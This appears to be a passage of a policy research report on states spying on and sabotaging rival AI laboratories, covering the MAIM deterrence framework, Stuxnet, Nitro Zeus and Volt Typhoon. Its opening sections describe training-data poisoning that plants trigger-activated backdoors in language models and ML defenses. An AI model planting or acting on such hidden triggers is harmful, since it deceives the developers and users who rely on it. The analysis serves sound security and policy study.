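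The study also has limited relevance to sabotage, because its poisoned models worked normally unless someone used the trigger. A state that wanted to delay a rival's project would need to make the model worse in general or make the training run fail, and the experiments do not show that 250 documents could do either. The results are more relevant to a state that wants to plant a weakness in a model its rival will later rely on. An intruder who could change the training code or its settings might damage a run with even less data, but would need deeper access and a good understanding of the project.

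An attacker may not need to break into a laboratory to poison its training data, because laboratories collect much of that data from the public internet. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of one widely used training dataset. Poisoned documents in a laboratory's data are therefore weak evidence that anyone has been inside its network.

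Access still gives an attacker an advantage. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into the training data, rather than by the number of documents they could write. A person who posts poisoned pages online cannot be sure that a laboratory will collect them or that its filters will let them through. An intruder who can change the final dataset avoids both problems. Anthropic still calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because defenders can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has acted. But inspection takes time, which a government in a crisis may not have.

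### Hoffman's case for early intrusion

Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, argued that machine learning would push states to break into one another's networks earlier and more deeply. His paper, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is about AI systems that defend computer networks by recognizing malicious software or spotting intruders.

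To get past such a system, an attacker has to know how to fool it. The flaw lies in what the system has learned from its data, and it is much easier to find with access to the training data or the model itself. In one case that Hoffman describes, security researchers worked out how a commercial antivirus product classified files and found a way to disguise malicious ones. The product then classified 84 percent of 384 malicious files as harmless. The researchers worked from public information, and the maker said it soon fixed the flaw. A state's most important defenses would be less exposed, so an attacker might have to break into the environment where developers train them.

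The attacker could also create a flaw there. In an experiment that Hoffman cites, researchers tampered with one percent of a system's training data and got the system to accept specially marked malicious files 97 percent of the time. Souly and colleagues later needed a share thousands of times smaller for their largest model, though they planted a very different behavior. A system may be easier to attack during development than after it is finished, and a flaw planted in a model that other developers build on can spread to many products. To plant a flaw this way, the attacker must have access before the defender finishes training.

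Defenders also have a reason to intrude. Developers cannot patch a flaw in a trained model as they would in ordinary software. They usually retrain the model on examples of the attack, which may make it vulnerable to a different one. If no model can resist every attack, a defender gains a lot by learning which attack a particular enemy is preparing, and the most direct way to learn this is to look inside that enemy's networks.

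An intruder found in a defensive system's training environment may only have copied the model, but the copy could be enough to discover how to defeat the system. Hoffman thinks the owner might have no quick way to find out whether the intruder has done so. In a crisis, the owner would be more likely to assume the worst.

He presents this as a speculative worst case. It assumes that machine learning will become central to cyber defense and that its known weaknesses will persist. If researchers learned to build models that resist deception, defenders would have less reason to spy on attackers, but attackers would have more reason to sabotage a model before its owner deployed it. If machine learning never made much difference to defense, attackers would not need to intrude any earlier than they do now.

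Some of this applies directly to frontier laboratories, whose models also learn from data that an intruder might corrupt and are easier to search for weaknesses once copied. A flaw can be planted mostly before and during training, so a state that wanted that option would need access early. General-purpose models may also be becoming more like Hoffman's defensive systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting expected defenders to use AI increasingly to find and repair software flaws. If a government's networks depended on a laboratory's model for this, anyone who compromised the model could weaken those networks too.

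Hoffman's attacker needs to understand a defensive model because the model protects something else, such as a military network. A state that wants to stop a rival's training run has a different motive. It needs access to the machines, the code or the power supply, but it does not have to fool the model. It needs that access early because, as Buchanan explained, a precise attack takes preparation.

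The defensive motive for intrusion also applies only partly to AI laboratories. Knowing how far a rival's training run has progressed does not make a state's own models harder to deceive. But a rival's model may itself be a hacking tool. A state that spied on the laboratory to learn which attacks the model could carry out would have the same kind of defensive reason as the NSA had when it followed Chinese hackers back to their own computers.

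Hoffman's account of the victim's uncertainty is the part of his argument that applies best to AI laboratories. He ends by suggesting that the pressure to spy on or sabotage development might be just as strong in "other strategic areas of application". The poisoning results make this suggestion more plausible because they show that a model can look normal after a small change to its training data, though they do not show that any state has made such a change.

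### How alike spying and attack preparation look

Before an intruder has copied or changed anything, a spy's access and a saboteur's can be identical, but the victim can still learn something from where the intruder was. An intruder found only in a system that holds test results could measure progress but could not alter the training run from there, while one found in the system that prepares the training data could do both. A spy might enter the data system only to gather information, since the most reliable information about a run is close to the run itself, but the victim would have good reason to worry more.

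Permissions are better evidence, because if the victim can establish that an intruder could read files but not change them, it can rule out corruption through that foothold. A state that wanted only to watch could limit itself to read-only access, although it would give up the option of sabotage and might learn less. The victim would still have to trust its own records, which a skilled intruder may have altered, and consider whether the intruder had a second, undiscovered foothold.

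If the victim finds poisoned data or altered code and can trace the change to the intruder, it knows that the intruder went beyond spying. Finding no such change is much weaker evidence that the intruder only spied, because a change may be very small and may take effect only under a trigger that the victim does not know. The third condition for the cybersecurity dilemma, that the victim cannot tell in time whether an intruder is only spying, therefore holds most clearly when the intruder could have changed the data or the model. It holds less clearly for the theft of weights, because a laboratory that monitors its traffic well has a real chance of telling the difference.

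This doubt can be expensive even if the intruder only spied. A laboratory that cannot be sure its model is clean may have to check the data, return to a checkpoint from before the break-in, or repeat the run. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both released by early 2024. If the intruder had been present from the start of the run, there might be no safe checkpoint, and the laboratory might have to repeat the whole run even if the intruder had changed nothing.

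## Why would a state keep access ready for sabotage?

A state would keep access ready because it might otherwise get into a rival's systems too late to stop a dangerous training run. Breaking into a well-defended network and learning how to damage it can take months or years, and the run may finish first. MAIM's threat of sabotage therefore gives both sides a reason to hold footholds in each other's AI projects long before either has decided to attack.

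### What MAIM proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases MAIM on two fears. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might dominate all others, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone, including itself. The paper argues that rivals would rather disable the project than wait for it to succeed, because either outcome would threaten their survival, and that a state that expects this will not attempt the project.

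The paper's defenders think the threat is already practical. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. They describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax" and say the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years.

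The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that runs from spying to war.

| Rung | What a state might do | Access it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Follow the project's progress | A foothold that can read files, or a source on the staff |
| **Covert sabotage** | Degrade the training run in ways that look like faults, for example by poisoning its data | A foothold that can change files, and a good knowledge of the project |
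| **Overt cyberattack** | Shut down the chips, or their power or cooling, so that the victim is bound to notice | Control of the machines or of the systems that supply them |
| **Physical strikes** | Destroy data centers or power plants | None inside the networks, though the attacker must know what to hit |
| **Wider hostilities** | Attack or threaten things unconnected with AI | Depends on the target |

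David Abecassis wrote the critique *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It gives two reasons for starting with mild measures. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker can find out whether they are enough before trying harsher ones.

The threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented MAIM to general readers, says the United States "must make clear" its position on destabilizing projects. Each side's readiness has to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it and each knows that the other knows.

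### Why the threat needs standing access

Sabotage of a training run has to happen before the run ends. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and a rival takes 30 days to recognize it as dangerous. An attacker without existing access then has 60 days to break in, learn how the project works, prepare the sabotage and carry it out. RAND's upper limits for how long state operations take ranged from one year to several. Many operations would be faster, but the best-protected laboratories should take the longest to enter, and those are the ones a frightened rival would most want to stop.

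The deadline could be shorter still. MAIM's defenders most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. MIRI thinks it could plausibly go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. If it did, only an intruder who was already inside could act in time. Even if it took months to years, a state that waited to gain access would be taking a large risk.

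*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a broader MIRI research agenda, says that rivals must be able to detect a breakout and respond within the breakout time, which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. The agenda leaves open whether governments, which it calls slow, would develop the methods of sabotage early enough, and whether laboratories would have countermeasures by then.

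A foothold can also disappear while its owner waits, as Slayton pointed out in reviewing Buchanan. If a foothold has a 10 percent chance of failing each month, it has only about a 28 percent chance of lasting a year. A state that wanted to be 90 percent sure of still having at least one after a year would need to start with seven, and should expect to lose about five of them. The 10 percent rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that footholds fail independently. In practice, a victim who finds one will search for others.

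A state may also lose its access by using it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that each act of sabotage uses up a method while the victim strengthens its defenses, until no methods are left. A state that expected to sabotage a project several times would need footholds in reserve.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments would need little persuading, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They are answering people who doubt that states would see the danger in time. Their argument also implies that states will place footholds before anyone has crossed a red line, and that a laboratory may discover one when its government has done nothing to provoke an attack.

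Covert sabotage and most precise cyberattacks therefore meet the first condition for the cybersecurity dilemma in AI, which is that sabotage requires access well beforehand. Missile strikes do not require such access, nor does cutting off a rival's supply of chips. A government that relied on those methods would need to enter the laboratory's networks only to learn when to act.

### Stuxnet and Nitro Zeus

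The best-known case of sabotage through computers is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that attacked the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. The United States and Israel ran the operation under the code name Olympic Games, according to the New York Times story *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016). Although the facility had no internet connection, the attackers got malicious code into it several times, refining the code each time. Each version subtly manipulated the controllers so that the centrifuges spun out of control and broke.

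The worm escaped into the open in 2010, so researchers could study its code, and its purpose is well documented. Who built it is less well documented, because neither government has acknowledged the operation and the account of their roles comes from journalists and their sources. Buchanan said in an interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* that months if not years of reconnaissance inside Iranian networks came before the attack.

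Stuxnet is a mixed precedent for MAIM. It shows that a patient state can sabotage an isolated, guarded site. But Mazzetti and Sanger report that it destroyed 1,000 centrifuges and disrupted production only temporarily. MIRI puts the damage at 11 percent of the centrifuges the worm could have affected, so about 8,000 would have survived. An AI project might recover faster than Natanz did, since engineers can reload a training run from a checkpoint but have to replace a broken centrifuge.

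Nitro Zeus is closer to what MAIM requires, because the United States prepared the attack and never carried it out. The plan was to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Mazzetti and Sanger's sources described thousands of military and intelligence personnel, tens of millions of dollars, and electronic implants in Iranian networks. The NSA's Tailored Access Operations, the unit that had traced the Chinese hackers, was responsible for getting into a vast number of networks and "maintaining a presence" there. The implants could monitor Iran's activities and, if President Obama gave the order, attack its infrastructure, so an Iranian engineer who found one could not have known whether it would be used for monitoring or for attack.

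The planners knew only roughly how Iran's networks fitted together, and a power grid is harder to restart than to shut down. They warned that the effects on civilians could be serious.

American intelligence agencies also had a narrower plan for Fordo, an enrichment site inside a mountain. A worm would have destroyed the circuits that powered the centrifuges and their controllers. This damage would have been much more obvious than the manipulation at Natanz. The president could have ordered the attack as a covert operation, even without a war. Work on the plan accelerated in 2012 and 2013, as Iran filled the site with more than 3,000 centrifuges. It stopped after Iran slowed its enrichment during the negotiations.

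The makers of the documentary *Zero Days* learned of Nitro Zeus from current and former participants, whom the published account does not name, and the Times confirmed the outline in its own interviews. The White House, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment. Outsiders have no captured code or official document they could use to check the plan's scale or whether it would have worked.

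The United States shelved Nitro Zeus after the 2015 nuclear deal. In *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, Lin (2016) considered what might have happened to the implants it had already placed. He doubted that the United States had told Iran where they were. He thought it more likely that it had erased them, and most likely that it had left them in place. Leaving them made tactical sense, but he did not know whether it was wise. States that settled a dispute over AI would face the same choice. If they kept their access, either side might later find the other's implants and conclude that its rival had never meant to keep the agreement.

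### The disclosure problem

MAIM depends on the rival knowing about the threat, but a foothold is useful only while the rival does not know where it is. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, describes this difficulty. A nuclear power can show its missiles without weakening them, but a state that reveals a cyber capability lets its rival patch the flaw or reconfigure the system. Cyber capabilities are therefore more useful for carrying out attacks than for threatening them.

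In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that to coerce a rival, a state must communicate its threat clearly, make defiance more harmful to the rival than compliance, be believed, and assure the rival that it will be spared if it complies. Secret footholds make nearly all of this harder. That assurance is especially difficult to give under MAIM, because a laboratory that halted a project still wouldn't know whether the intruder had left its networks.

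A state can get around this problem by advertising its ability without revealing any particular foothold. Stuxnet's exposure did this for the United States by showing governments everywhere what a well-prepared attack looked like. But a general warning is easier to dismiss than a specific one. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff. If a rival did believe the warning, it would search its networks harder.

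A state could also let the rival find one foothold while keeping the rest hidden. The United States reportedly tried something like this with implants aimed at Russia, after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. According to Defense One, unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the operation was "designed to be detected by Moscow". On the most favorable reading, it was meant to warn Russia against further attacks. The operation was in its early stages at the time, so the report shows that officials thought this worth trying, but not that it deterred anyone.

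Delaney mentions that China might plant malicious code in American training runs or merely claim to have done so. Either could stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive work. A false claim would require no access to a laboratory's systems, so making it could not expose any. It might be effective because a laboratory has great difficulty proving that a model contains no hidden trigger. But the United States would have to react almost as if the claim were true, and it might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

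The upper rungs of the ladder avoid the problem, since a state can announce that its missiles are aimed at a data center without making them less accurate. But a state would be most reluctant to carry out the parts of the threat that it can most easily prove.

The problem would also shrink if laboratories agreed to stay vulnerable. Under MAIM, states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough to let a rival power watch the project and sabotage it. No one has shown how to build a defense that fails only against chosen governments. A laboratory that left itself open to China would probably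 also be open to Russia and to any criminal group that learned the same techniques.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

The best-known criticism of MAIM compares it unfavorably with nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction effective, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. They think MAIM lacks most of these features and doubt that it has the rest.

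Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore doesn't require forces that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of sabotage can discourage it whoever is responsible. This answers the points about retaliation and attribution as they apply to deterring the project, though an unattributed attack may still have other consequences.

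But the same reply exposes MAIM to a different objection. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM's central mechanism is striking first. In Jervis's terms, it gives the advantage to whoever moves early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Iran, however, could not retaliate by sabotaging a comparable American program. If two AI powers had footholds in each other's laboratories, each would have to worry about losing its access by waiting.

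#### Red lines

MIRI makes the most detailed case that MAIM has no usable red line. AI capabilities improve broadly, so a model that writes better software may also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will do, and they can make it much more capable after training. A state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

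Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line but add that deterrence does not require a precise one. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Early sabotage could make a limit clear if talks failed to.

They are right that an ambiguous threat can deter, but their example is less reassuring about mistakes. Everyone can see an attack that takes down a power grid, whereas outsiders cannot easily measure the growing share of a laboratory's research that AI does. The objection still holds in a weaker form. A vague line might deter a rival, but the rival could not be confident of staying on the safe side of it, and the state making the threat would face the observability problem that Arnold described in AI Frontiers.

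MIRI also finds the plan circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with espionage and move to agreed verification later. This breaks the circle, but it makes the first stage of MAIM depend on the same intrusions that create the cybersecurity dilemma.

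#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier version. Destructive code would have trouble spreading through chips of different makes run by different companies, and operators could turn off the power to contain it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects slowed down but continued. He admits the sample is limited, and the players' choices partly reflect the designers' assumptions.

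Mazarr similarly argues that neither country could physically attack the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that today's AI projects depend on a few enormous sites, and that protecting these sites would take time and money away from the race.

This objection is decisive only if the state wants to stop its rival forever. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. With a gap that size, a six-month delay would let the second-placed country catch up, so the leader would not have the overwhelming advantage that everyone feared. Delay would help a country with no strong AI program, such as Russia, much less. The saboteur would also have to delay the leader again whenever it pulled ahead, which is another reason to keep several footholds.

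#### Whether a determined rival would stop

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter. A state would lose its project whether it halted the work itself or carried on until a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well carry on.

The high stakes that MAIM assumes strengthen this objection. Suppose success would be worth a hundred times what the project costs, and a state whose project was sabotaged would lose only what it had spent. On average, the state then gains by continuing unless sabotage is at least 99 percent likely to succeed. If success were worth only ten times the cost, that threshold would fall to 90 percent. The more a government believes that superintelligence would bring world domination, the less a threat that might fail will deter it.

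MIRI allows that real leaders dislike risk and might give up a project that was very likely to fail, even if the average gain favored it. If they would not, the threat has to extend beyond AI, which shifts it from denying success to punishing the attempt and makes escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because it could push that state toward less dangerous methods, make it spend money on defense, and reveal its intentions through its persistence. These benefits are real but do not answer the objection, because they are smaller than the benefit of preventing the attempt, and a state that hardened its laboratories out of fear would reveal very little about its intentions.

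#### Whether the threat makes war more likely

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would be unstable. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, unable to tell when the critical moment had come, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might not dare to carry out the threat, because the victim could respond to a cyberattack with something much worse, possibly even nuclear weapons.

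Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race itself. In their view, states would fear a rival's superintelligence, and consider attacking it, even if no one had proposed a deterrence framework. They argue that MAIM would add clearer escalation ladders, talks about red lines and, eventually, inspections. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

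Their point about the origin of the fear is sound, and a world without MAIM could easily contain secret footholds and sudden attacks. But the stabilizing additions mostly require cooperation, while a state can create footholds alone. If states adopted the threats quickly and the inspections slowly or never, they would face the dangers that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe but lack the remedies.

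Mazarr would replace MAIM with formal promises between states not to attack each other's AI projects, backed by dispersed and hardened data centers that could survive an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no state would face a single moment when it was tempted to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience over disrupting technological progress. If leaders believed promises not to attack, they would have less reason to keep access for sabotage. But Mazarr also wants to know as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere. A government that followed his advice might still break into Chinese laboratories to learn about their work, and China would still have to decide what those intrusions were for.

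Delaney has since estimated how likely MAIM is to operate in practice, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The figures are his personal judgments, but they show how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it seems fairly likely. A government would not have to accept every step to keep access, because it might want footholds even if it gave MAIM only a small chance of working.

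### Would covert sabotage do little diplomatic damage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats covert sabotage as a way to slow a rival with little diplomatic damage. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, such as broken chips or faulty software, so a victim might blame bad luck. The Natanz attack offers some support for this, because the attackers refined their code and returned several times before the worm was exposed.

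Common faults can also lead engineers to suspect sabotage that never happened. Suppose a serious unexplained fault occurs in 30 percent of runs that nobody has touched and in 90 percent of runs that a rival has sabotaged. Engineers who thought sabotage 10 percent likely before the fault should think it 25 percent likely afterwards. Now suppose the rival has followed MAIM and announced that it stands ready to sabotage dangerous projects, and the engineers start at 50 percent. The same fault should then take them to 75 percent. If they blamed the rival, they would have good grounds but would be wrong one time in four. MAIM works only if the victim expects sabotage, and that expectation undermines the deniability that lets a state carry out covert sabotage at little risk.

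A foothold can also cause a fault that the intruder never intended. Syria lost its internet connection one day in 2012, and according to Snowden, someone trying to spy on the network had broken it by mistake. Buchanan, who recounted the episode to Defense One, could not say whether the details were true. But an intruder who spends months updating hidden code in a training cluster as engineers change the system around it could plausibly crash a run by accident. The laboratory might then find the foothold while looking for the cause of the crash, and an attack would be the obvious explanation.

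Hendrycks and Khoja also want a state to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival mistakes the sabotage for a broken chip, it will miss the warning, repair the damage and carry on. For the warning to work, the attacker has to let the rival recognize the attack, and should then expect the diplomatic damage it hoped to avoid.

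## What does Volt Typhoon show about access to the systems around data centers?

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. The case shows that a state can keep hidden access for years to the kinds of electricity, water and communications networks that data centers depend on. It is also a well-documented example of a government concluding that an intruder was preparing for sabotage rather than spying. The reasoning behind that conclusion works fairly well for an intrusion at a water plant but not for one inside an AI laboratory.

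### What investigators found

Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023 in *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques*, and American and allied agencies published an advisory alongside it. The group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted organizations in Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It said the group typically spied and, as quoted in Channel Futures' *Microsoft*, that the hackers' behavior suggested they wanted to spy and stay undetected for as long as possible.

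Nine months later the American agencies were much surer. In February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that they had "high confidence" the group was pre-positioning itself, or gaining footholds in advance so that it could attack quickly if ordered. They had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. In some networks they saw signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years, which would put its arrival well before the activity Microsoft had dated to mid-2021.

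Volt Typhoon usually entered through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device, then stole an administrator's password. After that it rarely used malware. It used the administrative tools already in the network, so its commands looked like ordinary maintenance. Security specialists call this living off the land. In some networks the group may also have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours.

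The agencies worried most about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. In one confirmed case, the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. CISA warned that such access could let them disrupt energy and water controls or manipulate the heating and cooling of server rooms.

One victim was a small public utility that supplies electricity and water around Littleton, Massachusetts. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) dates the break-in to February 2023 and its discovery to shortly before Thanksgiving that year. The intruders entered through a year-old firewall flaw. They took information about the utility's operational technology, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. But MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of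 an article on the case, credits the separation between the utility's networks with keeping them out of the controls. Much of the public detail comes from Dragos, a security company whose case study also advertises the product it installed there.

In December 2023, American authorities tried to disrupt the botnet that Volt Typhoon used to hide the origin of its traffic. The botnet, a network of hijacked devices, consisted mostly of old Cisco and NetGear routers in homes and small offices. With a court's permission, the government deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and cut them off from the botnet, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The protection was temporary because restarting a router removed it.

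The takedown removed one of the group's ways of hiding, but it already had another, and the campaign continued. *Silent Train* (2026), from Black Lotus Labs at Lumen, a large American telecommunications company, describes a second hidden network that the lab's researchers first saw in regular use in November 2023, shortly before the takedown. For each operation, the hackers broke into a fresh chain of devices, used it against a few selected targets and cleaned up afterwards. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told CyberScoop that the hackers could rebuild a chain "in less than two minutes", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). His team notified hundreds of victims over three years but cautioned that it had not seen all of the group's activity.

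Officials have continued to interpret Volt Typhoon as preparation for attacks on infrastructure. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, called it a campaign to "preposition access on critical infrastructure for attacks during crisis or conflict". The 2026 edition does not name the group, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary by the British institute BISI. But in October 2026 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing". He was speaking at the release of an advisory about a different Chinese operation, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

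### How the agencies inferred the purpose

The agencies inferred the purpose of the access from which networks the group chose and what it did inside them. They considered neither consistent with traditional espionage. They published no order or plan that stated the purpose.

A local water utility holds few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want, but control of its pumps could be valuable in a war. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 intrusions by saboteurs are into water utilities, compared with 2 of every 100 by spies. An investigator who had thought the two purposes equally likely should be about 91 percent confident of sabotage after finding an intruder in a water utility. But if spying is ten times as common as preparation for sabotage, the investigator should be only 50 percent confident. A strange choice of target may therefore not be enough to establish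 an intruder's purpose without other evidence.

The group's behavior supplied that evidence, because a spy would normally be expected to take information and this group mostly maintained its access. Once it had working passwords, it did very little except explore the network, and it returned to the same organizations over several years to check that its access still worked. In one network it probably copied the database of user accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. In another it copied the database twice in nine months. Security companies had also seen the group go quiet after stealing passwords, without taking other data.

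This argument depends on the victims' records being complete, but CISA reports that the group selectively deleted logs. The theft at Littleton is a weaker objection, because a saboteur also needs to know how the control systems work.

More recent evidence makes the group as a whole harder to classify. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) lists the removal of data among the uses of the second network, whose victims included defense contractors, government bodies and universities with military ties. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports that officials consider the group's targets useful for both gathering intelligence and causing physical damage. *Major Cyber Incident*, by Bamber and Shelley (2026) of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, describes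 a long-running espionage campaign that others have assessed as pre-positioning. The 2024 judgment remains persuasive for small utilities, but a defense contractor would need to know what the intruders did in its systems before classifying the intrusion.

The hackers may not have a single purpose. In August 2026, American authorities disrupted another Chinese operation, whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Prosecutors say the group behind it sold hacking services to both China's Ministry of State Security and its army, according to *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column in Blaze Media. If a contractor can sell the same access to both, the purpose of that access may change with the customer.

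### Why officials read Salt Typhoon differently

Salt Typhoon is a separate set of Chinese intrusions, into American telephone and internet carriers, which officials regard mainly as espionage. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information about court-ordered surveillance, and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. All of this is useful to an intelligence service, and China could use the surveillance information to learn which of its own agents the FBI was watching.

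The two groups differed mainly in what they took. Analysts could not have distinguished them by their targets or by how long they kept access. Volt Typhoon had also broken into communications companies, and a carrier's network is valuable both to a spy who wants to know who is calling whom and to a saboteur who wants to cut the calls off. Long-term access can also serve espionage. In August 2025 CISA and its partners described a Chinese campaign to gain such access to critical infrastructure around the world, and concluded that it fed a global espionage system.

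### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China denies that it is behind Volt Typhoon. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state agency, published a series of reports linking the activity to a ransomware gang. The reports accused American agencies and companies of inventing the Chinese connection, partly to win money from Congress. In July 2024 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the center had been accused of making "false and baseless" claims about American interference in research on the group.

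Neither government is neutral. The center belongs to the accused state, and the American agencies have not published most of the records behind their findings. But agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined the 2024 advisory, and Microsoft, Dragos and Lumen each described parts of the activity from their own work. These companies sell security services or cooperate with the US government, so they are not fully independent of it. Still, fabricating these findings would have required many organizations to maintain the same false account for years.

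The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting with American officials in Geneva the previous December. The newspaper's unnamed sources described the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. No transcript is public, and the interpretation comes from one side. If that interpretation is correct, it supports the agencies' conclusion, since a government that only wanted to collect secrets would have little reason to connect its hacking to Taiwan. The remarks would also show a state hinting at a threat without revealing where its footholds are, which is what MAIM would require.

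### What data centers need from outside

A data center usually draws electricity from the public grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. If the supply fails, batteries can power equipment for minutes while diesel generators start, at sites with enough generators. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and without cooling they must slow down or shut off, often within minutes.

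Many data centers remove heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a liter removes about 2.4 million joules, so a site using 100 megawatts would need about 3.6 million liters a day if it shed all its heat this way. Sites that recirculate water in closed loops or cool with outside air need much less, so an attack on a waterworks would affect them less.

An attacker with a foothold in the grid could stop a training run without entering the laboratory's network. MAIM's escalation ladder includes attacks on power plants, and this could have a similar but milder effect. The delay might be short if the laboratory had saved a recent checkpoint. It would be much longer if the attack ruined a large power transformer, since a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

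Outside suppliers may also be the easiest part of the project to break into. CISA found that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were smaller organizations that had limited security and provided critical services to larger ones. A laboratory could meet RAND's highest standard for protecting its weights and still buy electricity from a utility no better defended than Littleton's.

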